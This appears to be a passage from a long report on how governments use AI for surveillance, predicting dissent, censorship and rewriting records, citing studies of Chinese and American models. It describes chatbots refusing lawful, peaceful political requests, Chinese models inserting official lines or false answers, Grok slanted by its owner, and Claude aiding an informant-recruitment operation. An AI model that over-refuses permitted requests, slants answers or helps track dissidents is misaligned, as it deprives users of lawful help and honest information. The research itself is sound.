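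Operators whom Anthropic linked to S2T, an Israeli-Singaporean commercial surveillance company, went further and tried to sort whole populations. They gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time from users in Iran and the Gulf and asked for each writer's location, political leanings and social group, such as "clerical", "military" or "youth", with a confidence rating for every answer. Anthropic banned the account while the project was still a pilot. The confidence ratings may have made the results look more scientific than they were, because they came from the same model as the guesses.

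Shanghai's courts and prosecutors use the 206 System, built by iFlyTek, to help decide whether to arrest a suspect or grant a suspended sentence. It assesses how dangerous the person is to society. Two academics who had inside access found that decisions on arrest, bail and home surveillance drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation, but did not fully disclose the data, the algorithm or its accuracy. This makes a score harder for a defence lawyer to challenge than the opinion of a police officer, whom the lawyer can question about his reasons.

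### Acting on the results

In Hangzhou, a police system matched a man in the street to a known fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. During the 2022 protests against China's Covid lockdowns, police tracked down even people who had covered their faces and went to their homes to warn them against protesting. Software did much of the searching in cases like these, but officers still had to make the arrests and give the warnings.

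AI can also handle some of an officer's conversations. A Chinese operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to recruit informants in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. Claude wrote messages in Syrian dialect, translated replies as they arrived and played an expert who checked whether the approach was convincing. It declined several requests, including one for covert interrogation. The operator had picked out people with relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghur region of China. A model can help identify people with vulnerable relatives, but a threat against those relatives works only if Chinese police can reach them.

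Chinese courts acquitted just 418 people in 2024, a conviction rate of 99.7 per cent, so AI can hardly make a conviction more certain, but it can make one quicker. Anhui Province reported that a system for theft, dangerous driving and similar cases had cut prosecutors' reviewing time by 50 to 70 per cent. In Shanghai, prosecutors use an AI system that recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. Those who want to be more lenient than it recommends must explain why, fill in a form and send it to a superior. They can still reject the recommendation, but doing so now means more work and leaves a record of who did it.

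Surveillance continues after sentencing. At Yancheng Prison, which holds high-profile inmates, cameras and hidden sensors feed a system that tracks prisoners around the clock and writes a daily report on each one. A prison in Guangzhou introduced a facial-recognition roll call that flagged signs of anger and prompted a psychologist to step in. Ryan and colleagues took these accounts largely from the Chinese press and did not test whether the software could recognise anger. Even if it cannot, prisoners who believe it can have a reason to keep their faces blank.

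### What a ban can stop

Anthropic banned the accounts behind all these operations, but this did not always end the surveillance. Lakana 360 runs on the Malian state's own computers and uses a language model stored there, so it kept working after the ban, though the consultant could no longer use Claude to develop it further. Klein told Axios that some other operators had switched to open-source models, which anyone can download, after Anthropic's safeguards and bans hindered them.

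They may not have lost much by switching. None of the surveillance operations had used Anthropic's most powerful models, and two of the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's test of unmasking ran on models that anyone can download. A government could run such a model on its own computers without any AI company seeing its requests.

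## Can AI pick out opponents before they act?

A government that reads everyone's messages still has to decide whom to act against, and it would like to find the organisers before a crowd gathers. A program can score every citizen on how likely they are to cause trouble, but someone must choose the threshold above which the police investigate. Wherever they set it, the program will flag some innocent people as threats (false positives) and miss some real threats (false negatives).

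In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) called this choice of threshold "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". With a lower threshold, the police catch more opponents but also harass more innocent people, who may turn against the government. They argued that better AI can change this trade-off but never remove it. They accepted that AI is good at confirming who someone is once the police have a suspect, which is the task in most of the unmasking studies. But they doubted its ability to find suspects among millions of people whom nobody has a reason to suspect.

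### Why rare opponents are hard to find

In a hypothetical country of 100 million people, 10,000 are organising against the government. A test flags 99 per cent of the organisers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 9,900 organisers and 999,900 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged is an organiser.

Let p be the share of organisers in the population, s the share of organisers whom the test flags, and f the share of innocent people whom it flags. The share of flagged people who really are organisers is then:

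ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When as few as one person in 10,000 is an organiser, the result depends mostly on f, the share of innocent people wrongly flagged. Raising s, the share of organisers correctly flagged, from 99 to 100 per cent would find only another 100 organisers, while halving f would spare about 500,000 innocent people.

The police could raise the threshold. Suppose the stricter test flags 60 per cent of organisers and 0.01 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 6,000 organisers and 9,999 innocent people, a manageable number of files, but it would miss 4,000 organisers, who could easily be enough to start a protest.

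Anastasopoulos and Lian used a similar example and concluded that no amount of processing power could change the arithmetic. This is true of a single test with fixed error rates, but a state with cheap AI can test people more than once.

### Checking the same people again

Suppose a second AI check, as accurate as the first, examines only the million or so people whom the loose test flagged. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, 9,801 organisers and 9,999 innocent people remain flagged. The police then have as few false alarms as with the strict test, but miss 199 organisers instead of 4,000. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each of their AI agent's searches, and at that price the second check would cost between $1 million and $4 million. A third independent check would leave about 9,700 organisers and only 100 innocent people flagged, so the police would almost no longer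 have to choose between missing organisers and flagging innocent people.

Two checks are independent if an innocent person flagged by the first is no more likely than any other innocent person to be flagged by the second. Running the same model twice on the same messages would not achieve this, because a novelist writing about a revolution will probably look suspicious both times. Using another company's model might help a little, but the input would still be the same messages.

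A second check should help more if it uses different evidence, since the novelist's travel and bank records may look ordinary. But a student who shares a flat with an organiser may look guilty in her messages, movements and rent payments only because they live together. If the second check repeated 10 per cent of the first one's false alarms, instead of 1 per cent, it would leave ten times as many innocent people on the list.

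| Test | Organisers found | Organisers missed | Innocent people flagged | Organisers among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose test | 9,900 | 100 | 999,900 | 1.0% |
| Strict test | 6,000 | 4,000 | 9,999 | 37.5% |
| Loose test and independent second check | 9,801 | 199 | 9,999 | 49.5% |
| Loose test and second check that repeats 10% of false alarms | 9,801 | 199 | 99,990 | 8.9% |

The police can also start with a smaller group. In 2022, people in the Chinese province of Henan rushed to withdraw their money from rural banks after a corruption scandal. Local officials reportedly stopped depositors from travelling to protest by turning their Covid health codes red. The officials hardly needed a prediction, since anyone could guess that people who might lose their savings would be angry. If 1,000 of 100,000 depositors were planning a protest, even the loose test would flag 990 of those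 1,000 and only 990 others. But the police would learn nothing about people outside the group.

Not every flag has to lead to an arrest. A low score might only cause software to read someone's messages more closely, which the person would never notice and so would not resent. The police could reserve home visits and arrests for people with much higher scores.

Repeated checks do little to catch organisers who leave no trace. If an organiser leaves her phone at home and makes her plans in person, the first check may clear her, and she will not be checked again. The example's 99 per cent is an assumption, and a generous one for people who know they are being watched. Some future protesters, like the late joiners in Kuran's theory, have not yet decided whether to protest, so there may be no plan to find until the day of the protest.

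### When false alarms create opponents

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example comes from China. Since March 2022, its internet regulator has required large platforms to register any recommendation algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and to update the entry when the algorithm changes. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were among the first to file. Anastasopoulos and Lian saw the registry as a sign that Beijing supervises the settings of AI systems as well as their results. But the registry covers companies' algorithms for recommending content, so it gives little evidence of how the police set their own thresholds.

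Local officials have a strong reason to set thresholds low, since a protest can damage their careers more than wrongly keeping many residents at home. If their controls cause too much anger, the central government loosens them. Anastasopoulos and Lian called this cycle of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

They applied the idea to China's "zero-covid" policy. The Health Code app gave each person a green, yellow or red status, which could decide whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or even leave home. It wrongly coded some people red, with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. In October 2022 someone hung banners attacking the "dictator" from Sitong Bridge in Beijing. In November, people in several cities protested against the lockdowns, many holding up blank sheets of paper, which showed dissent without any forbidden words for a censor to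 find. These became known as the White Paper protests. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping easing of the rules. It later punished some of the protesters.

This is weak evidence about political prediction, because the Health Code was designed to estimate the risk of infection and the government was also under economic pressure to end the lockdowns. It is better evidence that controls on innocent people can turn them into opponents. In the imaginary country, if 1 per cent of the 999,900 people wrongly flagged became organisers as a result, that would add 9,999 organisers, more than the police had caught.

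### Rulers who accept the false alarms

Some governments seem to mind this very little. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published leaked Chinese documents about the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that gathers data on people in Xinjiang and lists those it rates as suspicious. The Chinese government called the documents fabricated, but experts the ICIJ consulted judged them authentic. Over about a week in June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, the authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, detained 706 on criminal grounds and put 2,096 under surveillance. They listed another 5,508 as "temporarily unable to be detained". The documents included instructions to arrest people unless officials could rule out suspicion, which reverses the usual burden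 of proof.

Another document concerned Zapya, a file-sharing app. The platform had found 1,869,100 Uyghur users of the app, and officials said 32 of them had joined terrorist organisations. That is about one in 58,000, an even lower rate than in the imaginary country.

The loose test flags 101 innocent people for every organiser it finds, but a ruler can still be acting rationally in jailing them all if he thinks that missing one organiser would harm him more than jailing 101 innocent people. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011), in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, built a model of this kind and compared it with records of Stalin's repressions. In their model, a dictator with poor information about his enemies knowingly kills and imprisons people who are not enemies. Better information could therefore make such a ruler's terror more selective, so AI might spare many innocent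 people while making the regime harder to oppose.

Mass arrests still harm even a ruler who feels no pity for the victims. In 1937 and 1938 Stalin's police arrested more than half of the Soviet Union's high-ranking officers. A study by Alexei Zakharov and Konstantin Sonin found evidence that the purge contributed to the Red Army's failures when Germany invaded in 1941.

Punishing too many innocent people could also weaken deterrence. Under the loose test, an organiser has a 99 per cent chance of being flagged and an innocent person only 1 per cent, so obeying is still much safer. In some villages in southern Xinjiang, police reportedly had orders to detain nearly 40 per cent of the adults, so obedience offered much less protection. But Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the ICIJ that the apparent randomness was deliberate, because people who do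 not know what will get them arrested are afraid all the time.

The calibration dilemma depends on whom the state is watching. In Xinjiang, the government used a very low threshold for suspecting members of a minority of about 11 million people, in a country of 1.4 billion. Treating the other 99 per cent this way would be far more dangerous for the government, because they include the families of the police and the army.

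### What fear does to the data

In all these examples, the program's accuracy is taken as given, but repression may reduce it. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". A program learns from examples, and people who are afraid produce misleading ones. They profess views they don't hold (preference falsification) or say nothing, and censors delete much of what bolder people write. The program then learns what people dare to say in normal times, which may be a poor guide to what they will say in a crisis.

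Yang tested this on censorship. In an early version of the study, described by Farrell (2023) in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company had built to detect politically sensitive content. Training on more posts from censored platforms improved accuracy very little. Posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter helped much more, because they contained the kinds of criticism that people avoided on Weibo. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang found that AI censorship became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises.

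Farrell saw the study as evidence against Harari's argument that AI favours central control. Farrell and two colleagues had replied to Harari that officials will falsify figures that their careers depend on, and that AI will not prevent this. Anastasopoulos and Lian added that local officials may hide unrest when Beijing wants calm and exaggerate threats when it wants vigilance.

The data problem is probably smaller for today's language models than for the model in Yang's experiment. These newer models were trained on enormous amounts of text written outside China, so they can recognise a call to protest even if no local user has dared to post one. A state that reads private messages also sees franker material than it would find on Weibo, at least until people learn that it is reading them.

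Predicting who will organise a protest is harder than recognising a forbidden post, because the program needs examples of people who later organised one. Police records mostly show whom the police arrested. A program trained on them may learn to pick out the kinds of people officers already suspect, and each new arrest will seem to confirm its predictions.

### Has surveillance AI reduced protest?

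The best field evidence is now several years old and concerns facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined Chinese government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. It found that local police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. Because police bought the most in the most restless places, a simple comparison between places could make the technology look useless or even counterproductive.

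To get round this, the four economists used the weather, which officials cannot control. When there was unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain helped to predict whether a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, would have unrest too. Weather that favoured unrest led to less of it where the police already had more AI. Increasing the police's stock of AI by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much places differ, cut the weather's effect by a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half, but cameras alone had no such effect. Nor did facial-recognition contracts for public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks, which suggests that the result was not simply due to some local governments being richer or more modern.

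The main estimate was fairly imprecise. In its simplest form, it narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5 per cent level, though it reached that level once Beraja and colleagues adjusted for differences in population. Unlike the weather, AI purchases were not random, so police forces that bought more may have differed in other ways too. Beraja and colleagues also said they did not think AI was the main reason for China's political stability.

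Their result does not show that the police found opponents in advance, because facial recognition can also help officers identify people after a protest, and people who expect this may stay at home. This fear can deter people even when the software is poor. Anastasopoulos and Lian called this effect the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching.

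The bluff can fail when enough people are angry. The White Paper protests took place after the period that Beraja and colleagues studied, when China had even more surveillance. In Iran, the government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but many women kept breaking the rules. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian wrote that the government survived by having its forces fire on the crowds, and that more than 30,000 people may have died.

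## How does AI censor what people can say and learn?

A government can use AI to delete what people write to each other, and it can make the AI systems people consult withhold information. AI has made deletion faster and cheaper, while withholding answers is a newer practice that is harder for outsiders to measure. When censors delete a post, its author usually finds out, and researchers can count the deleted posts. When a chatbot declines to answer a question, only the person who asked sees the refusal. If the chatbot leaves something out of a fluent answer, even that person may not notice.

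### Deleting posts

King and colleagues studied posts from China from the first half of 2011, when people did most of the censoring and usually took up to a day to remove a post. AI now does much of this work. Ryan and colleagues found that Chinese platforms use it to scan text, images, audio and video, flag likely violations and delete banned material within seconds. This speed matters most when people are trying to organise, because a call to gather that stays up for a day can reach thousands of people who were waiting for someone else to go first.

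China holds companies responsible for what their users post, so every platform has to censor. The largest companies now sell smaller ones the tools they first built for themselves. Baidu's Content Censoring Platform estimates how likely an item is to break a rule, then blocks it, slows its spread or sends it to a human reviewer. Customers can run the software on their own computers, which suits state bodies that have to keep their data in China. Tencent sells a similar service called Tianyu. Another Tencent system gives risk scores to users as well as posts, and increases the penalties for repeat offenders. It can also check nicknames, group chats and announcements in workplace software.

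ByteDance filters videos on Douyin, its Chinese version of TikTok, before the recommendation algorithm distributes them. The company can block a politically sensitive video or show it to fewer people. In the second case, the author can still see the video and may conclude that nobody was interested in it.

Most of these descriptions come from the companies' own marketing, and job advertisements are less flattering. Ryan and colleagues examined about 100 advertisements that Chinese companies posted for content reviewers in 2025. Employers wanted "political acumen" and a strong sense of what was newsworthy, and most often offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), a low salary for office work. Reviewers deal with satire, coded language and subjects that have only recently become sensitive. They also report the software's false alarms and the posts it missed, so that engineers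 can improve it.

Ryan and colleagues expected platforms to need fewer reviewers as the technology advanced. Language models have become better at recognising irony and slang since 2025. But part of a reviewer's job is to know what the leadership currently wants, and a model can't infer that from a post, however accurately it interprets the language, so someone has to supply that information.

### Three places to restrict a model

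A developer can restrict a chatbot through its training data, its tuning, or the instructions and filters around the finished model. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) compares what each method costs and how long its effects last.

Removing material from the training data is the most expensive method, because the developer has to train the model again from the beginning. Simple filters discard pages that contain banned words or come from banned websites, and a second AI model can pick out pages that express a banned opinion without using any banned words. A model can't describe an event that is missing from its training data unless later tuning, a user's question or a web search supplies the information.

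Tuning costs much less, and a developer can steer it by writing the guidelines or choosing the people who rate the model's answers. According to reporting that Ball and Hackemann cite, China's internet regulator requires each developer to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that its model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Downloaded copies of a model keep the effects of tuning, although the new owner can sometimes train them away.

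Standing instructions and filters are the easiest forms of censorship to add and change, but they leave the model's knowledge intact. Journalists at the *Financial Times* watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter checked the text after the model produced it.

Ryan and colleagues ran an experiment that helps distinguish censorship by filters from censorship by tuning. They collected 200 images, most of them on 12 subjects likely to trigger censorship, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. They asked four Chinese models and two American ones to describe each image and explain its significance. They tested two of the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM, through both a provider based in Singapore and an American one.

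Qwen answered fewer than 30 per cent of the prompts with sensitive images through Alibaba's own international service, and many of the others produced an error message about "inappropriate content". Through the American provider, it answered 98 per cent of prompts in English, 80 per cent in the simplified Chinese script used on the mainland, and 65 per cent in the traditional script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Most of the refusals in English therefore came from filters that Alibaba had placed around the model. The Chinese-language refusals that remained without those filters probably resulted from training. GLM answered nearly everything through the American provider, but through Zhipu's own service it answered no prompts about pictures of Party leaders or Uyghur protests.

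Alibaba's service also rejected some pictures of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches and the Indian farmers' demonstrations of 2020, which Ryan and colleagues had included for comparison. The filter seemed to treat any protest as sensitive.

A chatbot can censor by giving misleading answers as well as by refusing to answer. When Baidu's Ernie was shown a photograph of a Falun Gong protest in London and questioned in English, it described the Chinese government's persecution of the group. When the question was in simplified Chinese, it called the group a danger to public safety and urged the user to resist "the infiltration of cults". A researcher who tests only in English could easily miss what most Chinese users see.

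### What the Chinese rules require

China's rules for public chatbots took effect on 15 August 2023. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment before they release a model to the public.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turned these duties into numbers. It has been in force since November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by a think tank in Bratislava. Among other things, a developer must:

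- exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal or undesirable";
- check at least 4,000 items by hand from each body of training data, of which at least 96 per cent must pass;
- keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 categories of risk, and produce acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a random 1,000;
- make the model refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and fewer than 5 per cent of those it should answer;
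- maintain a list of at least 10,000 keywords.

Some of the 31 categories, such as terrorism, obscenity and invasion of privacy, would look familiar to any AI company. The largest group concerns core socialist values and includes criticism of the Party's leadership. In 2024, Fudan University and a state standards institute published test prompts to go with the requirements. They classified "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values, along with a question about how citizens can criticise government policy without breaking the law.

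The standard limits how many forbidden questions a model may answer and how many harmless ones it may refuse, the same two kinds of error that trouble police who try to predict dissent. But harmless questions are far more common, so a model can meet the standard and still refuse many of them. If people asked a chatbot a million questions and it should refuse 1 per cent of them, a model that only just met the standard would answer 500 forbidden questions and refuse nearly 49,500 harmless ones.

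The true number of needless refusals could be higher still. CEIAS pointed out that the harmless test questions are not public and that the companies most likely write their own. A company could fill its test with recipes and arithmetic, pass, and still refuse innocent questions about politics. It has good reason to refuse too often, since a needless refusal only annoys a customer, while the regulator can fine the company or shut it down over a forbidden answer.

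The regulator checks on AI companies. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a campaign the regulator ran between April and July 2025. In June the regulator reported that one developer, BaiChuan, had stopped using questionable data sources, and that other companies had made their software better at blocking political and pornographic content. CEIAS found that 611 AI services and 306 apps had completed the compulsory registration by November 2025.

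### What Chinese models would not say

Xu Xu and Jennifer Pan, who had worked with King on the earlier studies of Chinese censors, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

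When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The five models from outside China refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

Some answers were completely wrong because the model disputed the question, left out the main point, or made something up. One model replied that there was no official information that Wei Jingsheng, a well-known dissident, was a democracy activist. Asked about internet censorship, a Chinese model said that the government managed the internet "in accordance with the law" and did not mention the Great Firewall. In a third case, a model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

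The story about Liu Xiaobo may have been an ordinary mistake, since models with little information about a subject often invent details. But censorship could be the reason the information was missing, if nobody in China was free to write about him. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the foreign models. DeepSeek was the most capable of the four Chinese models, so a general lack of ability probably does not explain its higher error rate.

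Pan and Xu considered whether something other than government rules could explain the refusals. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. If the cause were mainly that Chinese-language text is already censored, every model should have had similar trouble in Chinese and much less in English. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive questions, where Chinese models should still have done badly if the cause were that their developers had less money or different customers. The Chinese model that refused least, ChatGLM, was also the only one tested in a version that predated the 2023 rules, but it was developed at a university and may have differed for that reason.

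This is good evidence that Chinese developers restrict their models deliberately, but it doesn't prove that the rules caused them to do so. The models are also old. Pan and Xu tested most of them in 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, in 2025.

Pan and Xu thought refusals would do the most harm to people who knew little about politics. A student who asks a chatbot about Tiananmen Square to learn what happened may get no answer or a false one, while someone who asks to test the chatbot already knows. The restrictions can also affect tourists. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription praising Mao Zedong is nearby.

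### Changing only the country

A high refusal rate might mean only that a model is cautious about everything. To tell general caution from political censorship, Liu and colleagues tested newer models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, on 216 requests from an imaginary citizen about subjects such as pensions, elections and press rules. They wrote three versions of each request, one set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government.

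Half the requests asked for help organising other people, for instance in a petition, boycott or strike. The rest asked for help with research or writing that the citizen would do alone. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. Everything the citizen proposed was peaceful and lawful.

| Request to the four Chinese models, in English | Refused |
|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% |
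| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% |
| Supports the government, citizen acts alone | 23.6% |
| Supports the government, citizen organises others | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government, citizen acts alone | 41.7% |
| Opposes the government, citizen organises others | 65.7% |

Changing a request's setting to China raised the refusal rate by about 62 percentage points. Kimi offered a practical plan when asked to help with a petition in Canada. When Liu and colleagues changed only the cities, to Chinese ones, it declined and directed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain the refusal, since the rest of the request was the same.

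Asking for help to organise others raised refusals by 27.1 points, while opposing the government raised them by 15.0. Like the human censors, the models restricted potential collective action, even refusing more than half the requests to organise a campaign in the government's favour. When the citizen wanted to organise something with no political content, such as a book drive for a library, refusals rose by only 8 points.

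The models refused plain criticism more readily than the human censors, who had hardly cared whether a post attacked or supported the government. The newer Chinese models refused 42 per cent of critical requests that involved no organising, even though they could distinguish criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests rather than answer them, three of the four correctly labelled criticism as non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time. The fourth sometimes refused even to classify them. Companies may have chosen to let their models refuse too much because refusing too little is more dangerous for the companies.

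Liu and colleagues thought this excess would deprive the government of some of the useful information it gets from criticism. That is true of criticism that would otherwise have appeared in public. But a chatbot's operator can still read the questions the chatbot refused to answer, so a government with access to the company's records might learn about a grievance that other citizens don't hear about.

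When the experiment was repeated in Chinese, the effect of organising was almost the same, at 29.2 points, but the effect of setting a request in China fell to about 20 points. The models were more evasive in Chinese, where 23 per cent of their political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English. Counting only refusals would therefore have underestimated the censorship in Chinese.

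A broader comparison between Chinese and American models was inconclusive. Liu and colleagues compared refusals of 58 harmful political requests with refusals of 58 nonpolitical requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 points larger for the political requests, but the comparison included only four models from each country. About a quarter of the 70 possible ways to label four of the eight models "Chinese" and four "American" give a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). Leaving out two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, reduced the difference to roughly zero. The evidence for political censorship comes mostly from how each model's responses changed when the country changed, rather than from the overall totals.

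### Official lines in answers about other countries

CEIAS tested whether restrictions meant for questions about China also affect answers about the rest of the world. In April 2026 it asked four Chinese AI models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, on subjects from food to human rights, first in English and then in Mandarin. Claude, another AI model, scored how far each answer replaced material about the country in the question with material about China.

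When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 gave one sentence about Australia and then praised China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. It switched to official Chinese messages in about a third of its answers on sensitive subjects, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter. Qwen and GLM did so much less often in English. On the ten worst-affected subjects, the four models gave official messages in an average of 24 per cent of answers in English and 59 per cent in Mandarin. Even a question about Taiwan's national cuisine could bring the reply that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

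In this test, the subject of the question mattered far more than the country. This seems to contradict the finding that Chinese models treat China differently, but the two experiments measured different behaviour. Liu and colleagues counted refusals to help a citizen act, whereas CEIAS looked for slogans in answers to factual questions. CEIAS's percentages are also rougher, because it asked each question only once and reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various providers, some of which may add their own instructions.

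### Do safety methods help censors?

Alignment is the work of making an AI model behave as people intend. Developers use alignment methods to stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb, for example. Ball and Hackemann argued that these methods work equally well for censorship. A developer can tune a model to avoid answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre in the same way as answers about explosives. Techniques that help a filter recognise dangerous requests, however users phrase them, also help it recognise political ones.

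One reply is that refusing to help with certain harms differs from hiding public facts. A user whose chatbot won't explain how to make a nerve agent can still learn that such weapons exist, read about who has used them and argue about what governments should do. But a chatbot that won't describe what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 withholds information citizens need to judge their rulers, and protects only those rulers.

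Ball and Hackemann draw a similar line. They count the use of alignment as misuse when it violates internationally recognised human rights, including access to information, or when it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. They do not want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards have contributed to suicides and can help criminals. This distinction answers the claim that all refusals are censorship, but it does little to address their warning about the tools, since a government that wants to hide public facts can still use the methods. Some cases are also hard to classify. Democracies disagree about which insults count as hate speech, and a request for help with a protest is usually harmless but is not a request for facts.

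China has banned foreign AI models and requires domestic companies to restrict their own. This lets it have chatbots in its schools and offices and still control their answers about politics. Some people think the danger is exaggerated because a government that wants to censor AI can simply ban foreign models, but a ban alone would leave its people without the technology.

### Pressure on models in democracies

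In the United States, politicians and campaigners on both sides accuse AI companies of building political bias into their models. Conservatives have complained that chatbots favour progressive views on race and gender. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set conditions on the models that federal agencies may buy. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026) criticised the order from the left, arguing that it barred agencies from buying models that incorporate concepts such as "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", and tried to force companies to adopt the administration's ideology while claiming to remove bias.

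Mitra and colleagues described the American order alongside China's rules, but the order is much narrower. It applies to what the government buys, and companies can still offer the public any model without approval. The order could still affect the public, because maintaining separate versions of a model is expensive, and a company that wants federal contracts might give everyone the version the government will accept.

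A company's owner can also change a model without government pressure. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company xAI's chatbot. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. Later that year, Grok praised Hitler after xAI told it to be more "politically incorrect". These episodes became public quickly because the answers were so extreme, and a milder slant might have lasted much longer. Ball and Hackemann noted that the US Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering companies to censor their models, but might protect a company that chose to slant its own.

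Some American models are also more reluctant to criticise authoritarian leaders than democratic ones. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports tests of ten widely used models, nearly all of them American. They included models from Meta, which set up the Board to review its decisions about what users may post. The researchers asked for politically critical material, such as protest flyers, about leaders and governments in ten countries. According to the Board's *An Export We Don’t Want*, five of the countries enforced laws against criticising the authorities and the other five did not. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive countries and 14 per cent of those about the freer ones.

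Results varied widely between models. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and all five against each of the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand, but wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also refused every flyer against Xi and the Thai king, but wrote every one against President Erdogan of Turkey, another of the restrictive countries. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests. Five requests per leader is a small number, and companies have since replaced several of these models, but the results for Claude Sonnet 4 are too lopsided to be chance.

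Liu and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern. The four American models they tested refused 22.9 per cent of the citizen's requests when the setting was China, and none when it was a foreign democracy.

A model might refuse in order to protect the user, since someone who hands out a flyer against the king in Bangkok could go to prison. But Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reported that the models often cited foreign laws even though the researchers sent their requests from Australia, where no such law exists. AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent*, a commentary from an American think tank, gave the example of people in Brisbane who want to demonstrate against events in China or Saudi Arabia. They would be breaking no law, but a chatbot might be less willing to help them than if they were protesting against their own government.

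The Board called this "censorship-by-proxy" but allowed that it may be unintentional. Nicolas Suzor, who wrote about the study for the Board, stressed that it doesn't establish the cause. According to a summary by DCN, a network of researchers to which Suzor belongs, the possibilities include biased training data, safety measures that interact in unexpected ways, and companies that failed to check. State media in the training data may account for part of it. Any of these could happen without a censor. Two models refused nothing, which suggests that a company could correct the problem if it chose to.

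## Can AI be used to rewrite the public record?

The public record is the documents, archives, news and reference works that people use to check what happened. In Orwell's novel, the Records Department changed it by rewriting old newspapers and burning the originals. A controller with AI can still alter or remove documents, but it can also change what language models learn by adding or removing text on the web pages that developers collect. It can also change what a model says when someone asks about the past, without changing any documents.

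A government can mislead people about the past by changing a chatbot's answers, without editing any archive, if few people look further than the chatbot. Suppose a national library keeps an accurate account of a massacre, but the country's most popular chatbot tells users that nothing unusual happened that day. The library's account harms the government only if people read it. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study by GDI, an organisation that tracks disinformation, reports that 60 per cent of web searches end without a click. The chatbot's operator can also change an answer back the next day, or give different people different answers. But anyone who visits the library can prove the chatbot wrong.

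China's rules give its government this power over the chatbots Chinese companies offer. But a government can also influence chatbots it doesn't own or regulate, because they learn from text it controls.

### State media in the training data

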